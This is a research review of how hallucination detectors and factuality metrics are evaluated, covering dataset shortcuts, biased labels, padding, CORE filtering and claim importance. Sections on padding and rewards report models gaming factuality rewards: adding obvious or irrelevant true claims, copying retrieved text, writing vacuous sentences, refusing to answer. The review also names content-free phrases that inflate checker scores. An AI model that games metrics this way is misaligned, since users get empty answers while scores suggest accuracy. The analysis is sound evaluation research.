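ChatGPT wrote the false answers in HaluEval after being told to make them plausible but incorrect. Chen and colleagues suspected that such errors are easier to detect than natural ones. For TRIVIA+, they collected 3,224 answers that three models gave to questions about supplied documents. Two to six annotators labeled each sentence, and an answer counted as hallucinated if any sentence was unsupported. Labeling was hard, and a single annotator was right only about 77% of the time during training.

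They then tested several detectors on HaluEval, TRIVIA+ and the questions in RAGTruth, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge with no training on the task, and a Mistral 7B model that they fine-tuned on each dataset's own training examples. The Mistral model's F1 was 0.996 on HaluEval but 0.67 on RAGTruth and 0.66 on TRIVIA+. They attribute the gap to HaluEval's artificial errors.

Prevalence differs between the three tests too. The reported scores imply that about 50% of the test answers are hallucinated in HaluEval, 18% in RAGTruth and 35% in TRIVIA+. They also imply the false-positive rates, so it is possible to recalculate F1 as if prevalence were 50% everywhere:

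| Detector | Dataset | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 | F1 at 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude judge | HaluEval | 87% | 24% | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Claude judge | RAGTruth | 86% | 20% | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Claude judge | TRIVIA+ | 82% | 29% | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral | HaluEval | 99% | 0.1% | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral | RAGTruth | 70% | 9% | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral | TRIVIA+ | 77% | 30% | 0.66 | 0.75 |

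The two detectors lost F1 for different reasons. The judge was about as good on RAGTruth as on HaluEval, so its drop from 0.83 to 0.62 is due to the difference in prevalence. For the fine-tuned model, most of the drop remains at equal prevalence. It had learned to recognize how ChatGPT writes a false answer, which made HaluEval easy, but natural errors don't share that style.

TRIVIA+ also has much longer source documents, with up to 94,000 characters. The judge's F1 fell from 0.71 on documents under 1,000 characters to 0.62 on those over 5,000, while the fine-tuned model's fell from 0.73 to 0.50. A lower prevalence among the long documents could explain part of this, but it can't easily explain why the fine-tuned model's F1 fell more than twice as much as the judge's on the same answers. Long documents therefore probably make the fine-tuned model's task harder.

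### A control that looks only at the wording

Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 detection methods, most of which use a model's internal states, on six datasets. They report that in four of the datasets, including HaluEval and TruthfulQA, the prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer. To find out how much the wording reveals, they built a control that doesn't use a model. It compares the words of the hallucinated answer with those of the reference answer, giving more weight to rare words.

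| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording control | 0.98 | 0.69 | not applicable | 0.77 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

These scores are AUROCs with Llama 3.3 70B. DRIFT, the paper's own method, is a probe trained on how the model's internal state changes from layer to layer. SAPLMA, from 2023, is a simpler probe trained on the state at a single layer. SelfCheckGPT compares an answer with ten more samples.

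The control's score of 0.98 on HaluEval suggests that a detector could do very well there from wording alone. But the control has the reference answer, which a detector in ordinary use would not have. Its score shows that true and false answers differ in wording, but is weaker evidence that a detector could tell them apart from one answer alone. In a more direct test, Hussain and Kantarcioglu replaced the supplied HaluEval answers with ones that the model wrote freely, and DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. The labels and prompt format also changed, so the experiment can't separate the effect of easy items from that of the shortcut of having both answers in the prompt. Prevalence alone can't explain the drop, because a change in prevalence would not have changed AUROC.

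On RAGTruth, almost every method scored near chance. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that all 22 fell between 0.43 and 0.57, although their main table has one at 0.39 and another at 0.78. But the labeled answers in RAGTruth come from older models, so the detectors were examining Llama 3.3's internal states as it read text it hadn't written. A detector that looks for signs of a model's own uncertainty might do better on answers that model wrote.

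The good results on HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields, also call for caution, because the paper reports two different scores for the wording control. One figure shows about 0.50, but the main table lists 0.77. If the table is right, wording helps on HaluBench too, though DRIFT and SAPLMA still beat the control by 0.14.

### Recognizing the task instead of the error

RAGTruth has a different weakness when researchers pool its three tasks. Models answered questions, wrote summaries, or turned structured data into text, and they made far more errors on the last task. Dubanowska and colleagues asked whether detectors were simply recognizing it. They compared several published methods with a rule that flags every data-to-text response and nothing else:

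| Method, on Llama-2 7B's responses | AUROC on all tasks |
|---|---|
| Flag every data-to-text response | 0.712 |
| SAPLMA | 0.704 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.714 |
| ReDeEP, scoring tokens | 0.733 |
| ReDeEP, scoring chunks | 0.746 |

ReDeEP, at the time one of the best published methods on RAGTruth, measures how much the model draws on the supplied text and how much on what it learned in training. When each task was scored separately, its token version had an AUROC of 0.64 for question answering, 0.58 for summaries and 0.40 for data-to-text, which is below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

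The scores in the paper imply that each task had 150 test responses, and that 123 of the data-to-text responses, 52 of the answers and 51 of the summaries contained hallucinations. Flagging every data-to-text response and nothing else therefore catches 123 of the 226 hallucinated responses (54%) and wrongly flags 27 of the 224 others (12%). The balanced accuracy and the AUROC are then both 0.71.

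About 73% of the pairs in the pooled AUROC consist of responses from different tasks. ReDeEP ranked 80% of those pairs correctly but only 55% of the pairs from the same task. The difference comes from a shortcut. Because prevalence differs between the tasks, a detector can rank responses from different tasks by recognizing which task each came from. The data-to-text prompts contain data in JSON format, and a simple probe on the model's internal states could tell these prompts from the others perfectly. ReDeEP could therefore use the format to recognize the task, though the probe result doesn't prove that it does.

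Reporting each task separately solves this problem. Dubanowska and colleagues note that the paper introducing RAGTruth did this, and that only some later work pooled the tasks.

### Labels that penalize long answers

*The Illusion of Progress* examines ROUGE-L, a score many papers use to decide which answers are hallucinated. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference, though not necessarily side by side. The score is the harmonic mean of the fraction of the answer and the fraction of the reference that this sequence makes up. An answer that scores below 0.3 counts as hallucinated.

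One question in the study asks when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference answer is "1813". A model replied with a 12-word sentence giving the author and the year. Only one word matches the reference, so the score is 2/13, or 0.15, and the correct answer counts as hallucinated. With a one-word reference, any answer of six words or more fails. The wrong answer "23 episodes", however, scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and counts as correct.

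The researchers compared these labels with those of a language-model judge, GPT-4o mini, on answers from two models to three sets of questions. They also had people check 200 answers on which the two methods disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement, the judge's agreement with the human checkers was 0.72, compared with 0.14 for ROUGE. The gap is probably exaggerated because the researchers chose only answers on which the methods disagreed.

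Switching to the judge's labels lowered many AUROCs. The largest drop among the published detectors was for perplexity, which is based on the probabilities a model assigned to its own words. On Mistral's NQ-Open answers, its AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, but that figure is the difference divided by the lower score. Relative to the starting score, the drop is 31%, or 27 points of AUROC.

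| Mistral 7B on NQ-Open | AUROC with ROUGE labels | AUROC with judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

With ROUGE labels, the best detector in the table just counts words. Eigenscore and eRank, which use internal states, had correlations with length of 0.89 and 0.80 for Mistral. Their high scores came largely from bad labels that partly measured length. Relabeling also lowered prevalence from 92% to 61%, but that alone can't explain a change in AUROC. Some scores rose with the judge's labels. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Llama's perplexity score went from 0.733 to 0.789.

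### When detector and labels share a bias

Only some labeling errors change which detector ranks first. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) distinguishes errors that are unrelated to a detector's scores from errors that correlate with them.

Suppose that a share a of the answers labeled hallucinated are really sound, that a share b of those labeled sound are really hallucinated, and that these errors are random. Then

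> measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

With a and b both at 10%, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would score 0.74, and one with a true AUROC of 0.70 would score 0.66. Random errors move every detector's AUROC toward 0.5 but don't change the ranking, apart from noise.

Errors that depend on length can reverse it. Take 1,000 answers, half of them long and half short, with 40% hallucinated in each half, so that length reveals nothing about truth. A label rule catches every hallucination but also counts the 300 long correct answers as hallucinated:

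| Detector | AUROC with correct labels | AUROC with biased labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks answers by length alone | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Ignores length and is fairly good | 0.80 | 0.67 |

Santilli and colleagues found this kind of reversal in practice when they scored eight methods with seven label rules, using four models and four sets of questions. Ranking answers by length did about as well as real detectors when the labels came from word overlap or from similarity between embeddings (numerical representations of text). It came last when the labels came from language-model judges. One reason is that several methods inherently depend on length. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, each below 1, so it tends to shrink as the answer gets longer. Of the label rules, the judges agreed best with human labels for 450 answers.

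Length remained more competitive in *The Illusion of Progress*, where it scored close to the real detectors even with a judge's labels. Refusals may partly explain this, at least for Llama. The paper counts them as hallucinations, and a sentence explaining that the model lacks information is longer than most short answers.

Using a judge for the labels creates a new problem if the detector is a judge too. Chen and colleagues scored the same detectors on TRIVIA+ twice, once with human labels and once with labels from a language-model judge:

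| Detector | F1 with human labels | F1 with judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with three examples in its prompt | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Judge with an optimized prompt | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The four detectors score nearly the same with human labels. With the judge's labels, which are only 75% accurate, the two detectors that are variants of that judge appear far better than the others. Prevalence also rises, from 35% to about 47%, but that would raise all four scores. Santilli and colleagues acknowledge the risk of using the same model for both detection and labeling, and they recommend checking any judge against human labels before using it on a new task.

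### Which detectors kept their lead?

Semantic entropy came through the relabeling in *The Illusion of Progress* best. It samples ten answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. With the judge's labels it had the highest average AUROC in three of the four settings, and it beat the best measure of length in all four. The lead was small when the prompt contained examples:

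| Model and prompt | Semantic entropy | Best length measure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no examples | 0.760 | 0.680 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, five examples | 0.773 | 0.751 |
| Mistral 7B, no examples | 0.712 | 0.645 |
| Mistral 7B, five examples | 0.732 | 0.713 |

A probe trained to predict semantic entropy did much worse in *PARALLAX*, with an AUROC of 0.54 on TruthfulQA. The test pairs a true and a false answer to the same question. The spread of a model's samples depends on the question, so it is the same for both answers and can't be used to distinguish them. The choice of dataset can therefore understate a detector's usefulness as well as overstate it.

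Among the methods based on internal states, DRIFT and SAPLMA kept a clear advantage on HaluBench. Both had an average AUROC of 0.88 over 12 models, compared with 0.56 for SelfCheckGPT. But they are trained on labeled examples from the dataset they are tested on. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT on one of the other five datasets, its AUROC on HaluBench ranged from 0.31 to 0.73. On TruthfulQA, DRIFT's lead over the wording control was 0.04, below the 0.05 that Hussain and Kantarcioglu require to conclude that a method uses more than surface features of the text.

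Dubanowska and colleagues got similar results with plain linear probes. Within the three RAGTruth tasks, the probes scored 0.64 to 0.69, better than ReDeEP on every task. In another comparison, using the settings that worked best across all tasks combined, the probes scored only 0.56 to 0.60. When the researchers trained or tuned five detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, all five scored between 0.48 and 0.55 overall.

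Language-model judges need no training on a dataset, which may be why their performance is steadier. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, compared six kinds of detection metric with labels from HaluEval and from three parts of BEGIN, a set of dialogues based on supplied knowledge. Two of the metrics give yes-or-no verdicts, and their F1 scores, averaged over the two classes in proportion to their size, were:

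| Metric | BEGIN, CMU | BEGIN, TC | BEGIN, WoW | HaluEval, dialogues | HaluEval, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

Guessing scores 0.50 to 0.56. Critic, a classifier trained on dialogues like those in BEGIN, scored as well as GPT-4 on BEGIN but no better than guessing on HaluEval. Two other metrics flagged every response in the first two parts of BEGIN. They seemed to work because one label is so prevalent in those parts that their verdicts mostly agreed with those of Critic and GPT-4. Kulkarni and colleagues call this a mirage.

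They also ran the metrics on TruthfulQA and dialogue responses from 37 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. These responses had no human labels, so this part of the study can show whether the metrics agree but not which is right. The metrics often disagreed about whether larger models hallucinate less. On TruthfulQA, scores based on similarity to reference text got worse as model size increased, while scores from Critic and GPT-4 improved. Some Gemma models tended not to answer, which lowered their similarity scores but improved their ratings from Critic and GPT-4. How a metric treats refusals can thus affect the ranking of models, much as prevalence affected results on NQ-Open.

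Even the steadier judges are unreliable on real conversations. On AuthenHallu, the best of six open models, Qwen3 32B, found 65% of the hallucinated responses with a precision of 63%, while Mistral 7B found 28%. Majority votes among three or five of the models did no better than Qwen3 alone, probably because the models often make the same mistakes.

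## Can obvious statements raise a factuality score?

A model that writes text also determines how many easy claims the text contains. If its score is factual precision, easy claims can raise the score without correcting anything. Suppose a text makes ten claims and six are supported, for a factual precision of 60%. With ten obvious true claims added, 16 of 20 are supported and the score is 80%, although the four errors are still there. If a text has E errors among T claims, adding k obvious true ones gives

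> factual precision = 1 − E / (T + k)

so thirty added claims would bring this text to 90%. The additions don't even have to differ from one another, because most metrics count a paraphrase of "she is a person" as a new claim.

Obvious statements can also raise the score of a long answer when no one is trying to cheat. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) tracked factual precision from the first claim of an answer to the last. When the key information was wrong, the score started low and rose as the answer got longer.

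### How CORE filters out padding

Jiang and colleagues designed CORE to remove obvious and repeated claims before anyone checks them. It works with any method of splitting and checking:

1. Split the text into claims.
2. Choose a list of generic claims for the domain. The list for biographies has nine, including that somebody knows the subject. A tester can write the list or have a language model produce it.
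3. Give each claim c a weight for informativeness, w(c) = −log P(c | list). A claim that is certain given the list has a weight of 0, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a weight of 6.9. A small language model estimates the probability from each statement on the list separately, and CORE uses the highest estimate. If a second model judges that the claim follows from a statement on the list, the weight goes slightly below zero.
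4. Find every pair of claims in which one entails the other. At most one of the two can stay.
5. Keep the set of claims with the largest total weight that respects step 4. This is an integer programming problem, a search for the best combination of yes-or-no choices under constraints. A further constraint requires a minimum share of the kept claims to follow from the sentences they came from, since splitters sometimes distort claims.
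6. Check the kept claims and report the share that are supported.

Here is the procedure on eight claims about Ada Lindqvist, with made-up probabilities:

| Claim | True? | Probability given the list | Weight | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is a person | yes | 1 | 0 | no, on the list |
| She has some abilities | yes | 1 | 0 | no, on the list |
| She has a doctorate | yes | 0.1 | 2.3 | no, entailed by the next claim |
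| She took her doctorate at Uppsala University | yes | 0.01 | 4.6 | yes |
| She took her doctorate in 1987 | no | 0.005 | 5.3 | yes |
| She has won a prize | yes | 0.2 | 1.6 | no, entailed by the next claim |
| She won the Halden Prize | yes | 0.001 | 6.9 | yes |
| The Halden Prize went to her | yes | 0.001 | 6.9 | no, a repetition |

CORE drops "she has a doctorate" because keeping it would rule out the claims about the university and the year, and its weight of 2.3 is less than their combined 9.9. Seven of the eight claims are true, so ordinary factual precision is 87.5%. CORE keeps three claims, two of them true, for a score of 67%. Adding twenty more versions of "she is a person" would raise ordinary precision to 96% and leave the CORE score at 67%.

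The weights also counter the trick of listing every possibility when a model doesn't know a fact. "The coin lands heads" and "the coin lands tails" would together score 50%. But the combined claim that the coin lands both ways is so improbable that it outweighs the two separate claims, so CORE keeps only the combined claim and the score is 0%.

### Scores before and after CORE

To test CORE, Jiang and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral write biographies that were either obvious ("has a name", "won't live forever") or repetitive, with one fact paraphrased about twenty times. They then trained Mistral and GPT-2, a much weaker model, to write this way when asked for an ordinary biography. The table gives factual precision under FActScore and SAFE:

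| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE | SAFE | SAFE with CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| Mistral, obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% | 84.8% | 29.6% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% | 80.6% | 14.5% |
| GPT-2, obvious | 82.2% | 0.7% | 70.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% | 36.0% | 4.4% |

Without CORE, GPT-2's empty statements score higher on both metrics than ordinary Mistral biographies. Repetition raised GPT-2's scores much less, probably because a model must produce at least one true fact before it can repeat it.

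In another experiment, the researchers took good biographies, made about half of their supported claims false, and then appended sentences from the padding models. Adding fewer than ten repetitive sentences raised the corrupted versions above the originals on FActScore, but with CORE the corrupted versions never scored higher than the originals.

These results show that CORE catches this kind of padding, but the test favored CORE because much of the obvious text closely resembles the list it uses to recognize such text. The study also had no human labels, so it can't show that CORE scores agree better with people's judgment of ordinary text. On medical questions, CORE lowered the score of Mistral's ordinary answers from 83.4% to 71.3%. Those answers may contain more obvious or repeated claims than biographies do, or CORE may have dropped claims that should have counted.

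### What gets past CORE

CORE uses the weights only to choose which claims to keep, and every claim it keeps counts equally in the score. "She is a chemist" is a safe claim, but CORE keeps it because it doesn't follow from "she is a person". In the example above, adding it would raise the CORE score from 67% to 75%. CORE removes generic claims and repetitions, but many safe claims remain.

A tester could add "is a chemist" to the list for this one request. Pham, Vu and colleagues automate something similar in *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026). They give an automatic checker the user's question in place of the source documents and call a sentence vacuous if the checker still accepts it. For a question about a song, "The song was released" is vacuous. This test would probably catch "she is a chemist", but not "Uppsala University is in Sweden", which the question doesn't imply.

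CORE also depends on the models that judge entailment. Scores from three such models correlated at 0.98 or more, but Jiang and colleagues made that comparison on ordinary biographies, not padded ones.

Informativeness weighting can give a high weight to a surprising but unimportant claim, such as the color of Lindqvist's front door. *MAD-Fact* (2025) weights claims by importance instead. A surprising claim can also be off-topic. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* describes a model that was asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, had little information, and gave the birthplace and career of the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa. Those claims are specific, so informativeness weighting alone would keep them. CORE has an optional relevance check for such cases.

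### Does rewarding detail help?

A model can also score well on factual precision by saying very little. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) points out that an empty output is factual by definition. Measuring recall could prevent this, but *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains that a complete list of the facts an answer should contain rarely exists. VeriScore uses its target K in place of such a list.

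Measuring recall against a target of K supported claims penalizes very short answers. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, a model that answered in a few words had the highest factual precision of six models on biographies, but its F1@K, which combines precision and recall, was below 0.04. However, the target can increase the gain from padding. With K at 20, a text with six supported claims out of ten has a precision of 0.6, a recall of 0.3 and an F1@K of 0.4. Adding ten obvious true claims raises both precision and recall to 0.8, so F1@K doubles. Scores also depend on which models are used to set K. When the study's pool included five variants that gave very short answers, K for biographies was 5, and the untrained model scored 0.44. When K was set from a single model's answers, it was 29, and the same biographies scored 0.33.

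Models learn to exploit such scores in training. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with several rewards and had GPT-4o compare the answers with those of the original model. The figures are averages over six sets of prompts:

| What the reward measured | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
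|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50% |
| Factual precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Factual precision and number of supported claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Factual precision and quality of the answer | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

Training on factual precision alone halved the number of unsupported claims. Adding a reward for detail raised factual precision further without reducing errors. As with the 60% text, precision rose because the model made more supported claims, in this case eight more per answer. Many of them were general statements with little bearing on the question, and GPT-4o judged the answers to be worse. Adding a judge of overall quality to the reward for factual precision largely fixed this problem.

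Padding also occurs in ordinary text. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found true but irrelevant claims in about two fifths of the long answers it examined. One model said it knew nothing about the garden designer Diego Suarez, then explained what garden designers do, and it scored 93% on the factuality part of the reward. For the untrained Llama model, filtering out irrelevant claims lowered factual precision by 7 points on biographies and 13 on general questions. The true effect is smaller, because human annotators agreed with only 55% of the filter's decisions to remove a claim.

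When a score measures whether a source supports a model's statements, copying the source is another easy way to score well. Pham and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to maximize the share of its sentences that retrieved passages support. That share rose from 87% to 99%, but answers shrank from 74 words to 14, and the proportion of copied text rose from 39% to 73%. With a penalty for copying, the model instead wrote more vacuous sentences (67%, up from 22%) and declined to answer more questions (65%, up from 6%).

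Rewarding only sentences that were supported, not copied and not vacuous produced better results. Across five datasets, the same model's vacuous sentences fell from 28% to 13%, and it wrote 3.0 supported sentences of its own per answer instead of 2.2. For a Llama model trained the same way, human annotators found 24.8% of sentences unsupported, down from 33.2%.

A reward based only on recall has the opposite weakness. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) reports that models also exploited rewards for covering the points on a checklist, and it also requires each part of an answer to be necessary and correct.

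### Phrases that make no claim at all

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, found that wording with no factual content can affect the scores of some factuality checkers. They tested six checkers that score how well a document supports a summary. To find phrases that might raise the scores, they looked for word pairs typical of high-scoring summaries and chose "the document discusses". They also tried a sentence asserting that the summary follows from the document.

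On their own, these phrases scored more than 0.2 higher than real summaries on four of the checkers: SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Appending them to real summaries raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the factual errors did. In one example, chosen because it was striking, MiniCheck's score for a claim about water having "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49. Scores from GPT-4o mini, prompted to act as a judge, barely changed.

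Unlike padding with true claims, adding phrases without content exploits a flaw in the checkers, which apparently learned to associate certain wording with accurate summaries. Newer checkers may be less susceptible. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) tested seven kinds of edit that should leave accuracy unchanged, including inserting an unrelated sentence from the source. Scores from a larger version of MiniCheck changed very little overall, though it had some trouble with negations. AlignScore and UniEval were less stable. The study didn't test phrases without content, so it doesn't show whether the larger MiniCheck is immune to them.

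Even a stable checker doesn't prevent padding. Pham and colleagues used that same version of MiniCheck in their reward, and the model still learned to write vacuous sentences. The checker correctly accepted these sentences because they were supported.

### Agreement with human labels on padded text

Developers often validate a checker by comparing its scores with human ones, and padding can make this comparison look much too good. Imagine three texts, each with five true and five false substantive claims but different numbers of easy ones. A checker accepts every easy claim and rejects five of the ten substantive claims at random:

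| Easy claims added | Factual precision, human labels | Factual precision, checker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 75% | 75% |
| 40 | 90% | 90% |

The scores match perfectly, even though the checker is guessing on every claim that could be wrong. Over the three texts, it would agree with the human labels on about 81% of individual claims, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.38. On the 30 substantive claims alone, agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.

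Copied sentences can have a similar effect in tests of faithfulness to a source. Pham and colleagues report that, according to the human labels in RAGTruth, 12.2% of the sentences that models wrote themselves are unsupported, compared with 1.9% of copied ones. A detector can therefore avoid many false alarms on RAGTruth just by passing every copied sentence.

To find easy items directly, Ramprasad and Wallace trained a small classifier to predict human labels from surface features such as word overlap. They called summaries "easy" if the classifier confidently got them right and "hard" if it confidently got them wrong. All six checkers had a lower AUROC on the hard summaries. Some of the drop is built into the method, since surface features predict the wrong label in the hard group and mislabeled summaries tend to end up there too. But the drop suggests that good average results depend partly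 on items that could be classified by word overlap.

Leaving out disputed claims can also make a checker look more accurate. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, two of the researchers labeled a sample of 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. VeriScore agreed with one of them on 80% of the claims and with the other on 75%. On the claims where the two researchers agreed with each other, VeriScore matched them 84% of the time. Even on those claims, they confirmed 97% of its "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. Its precision as a hallucination detector was therefore 65%, well below the 84% agreement rate.

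## Do detectors hold up on claims that matter?

A checker that agrees with people on most claims may still fail on the few that a reader depends on. A claim can matter because it is important to the question, because it is likely to be wrong, or because it would do harm if it were wrong. Suppose someone asks a chatbot what year the antibiotic amoxicillin went on sale, and the answer adds some background:

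| Claim in the answer | Important to the question | Likely to be wrong | Harmful if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The year it went on sale | yes | no | no |
| A journal reference for an early trial | no | yes | no |
| People allergic to penicillin should not take it | no | no | yes |
| The dose for a child weighing 12 kg | no | yes | yes |

Importance depends on what the user asked, the risk of error depends on the model, and harm depends on what someone does with the answer. A detector that relies on the model's confidence responds only to the risk of error, and imperfectly. It may flag a journal reference the model is unsure about but pass a popular misconception the model states confidently, even when that misconception is the direct answer to the question. A misplaced decimal point can cause harm even though it barely changes the text.

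Overall recall hides differences in recall between types of claim because it counts all errors equally. If 95 of 100 false claims are journal references and five are doses, a detector that finds 90 of the references and one of the doses has 91% recall.

Very few studies report a detector's results separately by the importance, rarity or harm of the claims. Some related work uses these properties for other purposes. *Beyond Precision* (2026) weights facts by importance to score the models that write text, and *DeepFact* (2026) uses importance and risk to choose which claims people should label.

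### One false fact among 22 claims

The largest test that accounts for the importance of claims is in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*. GPT-4o wrote paragraph-long answers to 6,733 queries from six datasets, then made two altered versions of each answer, one omitting the most important piece of information and one falsifying it. For a question about Geronimo's tribe, the falsified answer replaces "Apache" with "Sioux" and leaves the rest unchanged, including a later mention of the Chiricahua Apache.

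The paper's own metrics, VITAL, add a step to the usual process of splitting a response into claims and checking each one. GPT-4o labels each claim as vital, okay or less important for answering the query, regardless of whether it is true. VITAL precision is the share of vital claims that are supported.

| Queries | Share of claims supported | Unaltered answer | Key fact missing | Key fact false |
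|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer | all claims | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Single-answer | vital claims | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Open-ended | all claims | 83.6% | 83.6% | 78.8% |
| Open-ended | vital claims | 82.7% | 82.9% | 75.4% |

On single-answer questions, falsifying the key fact lowers ordinary factual precision by 6 points and VITAL precision by 24, mostly because VITAL counts only the four or five vital claims among the roughly 22 in an answer. The averages imply that the edit adds about 1.3 unsupported claims, nearly all of them vital. VITAL keeps the other 18 claims from diluting the error, but it doesn't check claims any better than the ordinary metric does. It helps much less on open-ended queries such as requests for a biography, where GPT-4o labels 11 of 29 claims as vital.

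A stricter version flags an answer if any of its vital claims is unsupported. On single-answer questions, it flags 89.5% of the falsified answers, but also 45.0% of the unaltered ones. At those rates, 67% of its flags would be correct if half of the answers were falsified, but only 9% would be correct if 5% of the answers were falsified. It does worse on open-ended queries, flagging 73.8% of falsified answers and 52.7% of unaltered ones.

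Some of the flags on unaltered answers may be correct, because GPT-4o makes mistakes and the reference documents may not cover everything it wrote. The false-positive rate is therefore at most 45.0%, but the true rate is unknown because nobody labeled these answers by hand. The test also can't show whether people would find the same claims important, because GPT-4o wrote the answers, altered them, judged which claims were vital and checked them.

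Omissions are harder to catch. The strict version flags 42.2% of answers that omit the key fact, a slightly lower rate than for unaltered answers, because leaving out a fact adds nothing false. A companion measure checks whether the answer covers every vital fact in the reference documents. It flags 68.1% of answers with a missing fact, but also 54.3% of unaltered ones.

### Is a claim important because many models make it?

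*MAD-Fact* uses a finer scale of importance. In its example, two answers each contain one false claim. One answer correctly names the Zhuang as China's largest ethnic minority but gives an outdated population figure. The other names the Han, who are the majority. Ordinary factual precision counts the two errors equally.

To set the weights, three strong models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3 Opus) answer the same question. A claim gets a weight of 4 if all three answers contain it, 3 if two do and 2 if only one does. Weighted precision is the total weight of the true claims divided by the total weight of all claims.

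This assumes that what many models mention is important, but models also tend to agree on the obvious. All three models would probably call Ada Lindqvist a chemist. Suppose a text says she is a chemist (weight 4), names her university correctly (weight 3), and gets the year of her doctorate wrong (weight 2). Ordinary factual precision is 67%, but weighting raises it to 78%, because the safest claim counts twice as much as the error. CORE's informativeness weights would rank the three claims in the opposite order.

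False claims may also get too little weight. If the weight depends on whether a claim matches what the three models wrote, a badly wrong answer such as "the Han" may match none of them. Matching claims by topic could avoid this, but the definition of the weights doesn't require it.

The evidence for the weights is weak. Two people rated models' answers to 50 questions, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with an F1 score that uses these weights. The reported p-value of 0.036 is consistent with a correlation over nine points, one for each model. A correlation between model averages does little to show whether the weights identify the important claims within an answer.

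### What people consider the main claim

The most direct test by claim importance is *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), which uses 1,913 claims from answers that eleven models gave to 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Nobody edited the answers to insert errors. Three professional annotators checked each claim against web pages and labeled its role. If the question is whether an ambulance is free in Japan, "calling an ambulance is generally free" is a main claim, and a statement about hospital fees is supplementary. Only a quarter of the claims were main claims.

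Six models then labeled the claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, using text from the web page that the annotators had relied on:

| Model | Accuracy, all claims | Accuracy, main claims | Accuracy, supplementary claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 64.8% | 56.3% | 68.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 69.9% | 64.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 74.1% | 69.7% | 75.4% |
| LLM-jp-4 | 74.1% | 71.0% | 74.6% |
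| GPT-5.1 | 74.1% | 70.7% | 74.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 67.0% | 77.0% |

Every model was less accurate on the main claims, by 3.6 to 12.4 points, and the gap was statistically significant for three of the six. The mix of labels can't explain this, because it was almost the same in both groups, with 15% of claims refuted in each. Llama-3.1-Swallow's accuracy on main claims was 56.3%, barely above the 54.3% that a model would get by labeling them all as supported.

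The ranking also changes on main claims, where Sonnet 5 is significantly worse than GPT-5.1 despite having the highest accuracy on all claims combined. Supplementary claims determine the overall ranking because there are more of them, much as easy claims did for detectors A and B.

The gap may be larger here than elsewhere because the questions come from rumors. A main claim usually addresses the disputed point directly, while the supplementary claims can be routine background. Accuracy over three labels doesn't show whether the models missed more false main claims or wrongly rejected more true ones. With only 70 refuted main claims, an estimate of recall on them would be imprecise.

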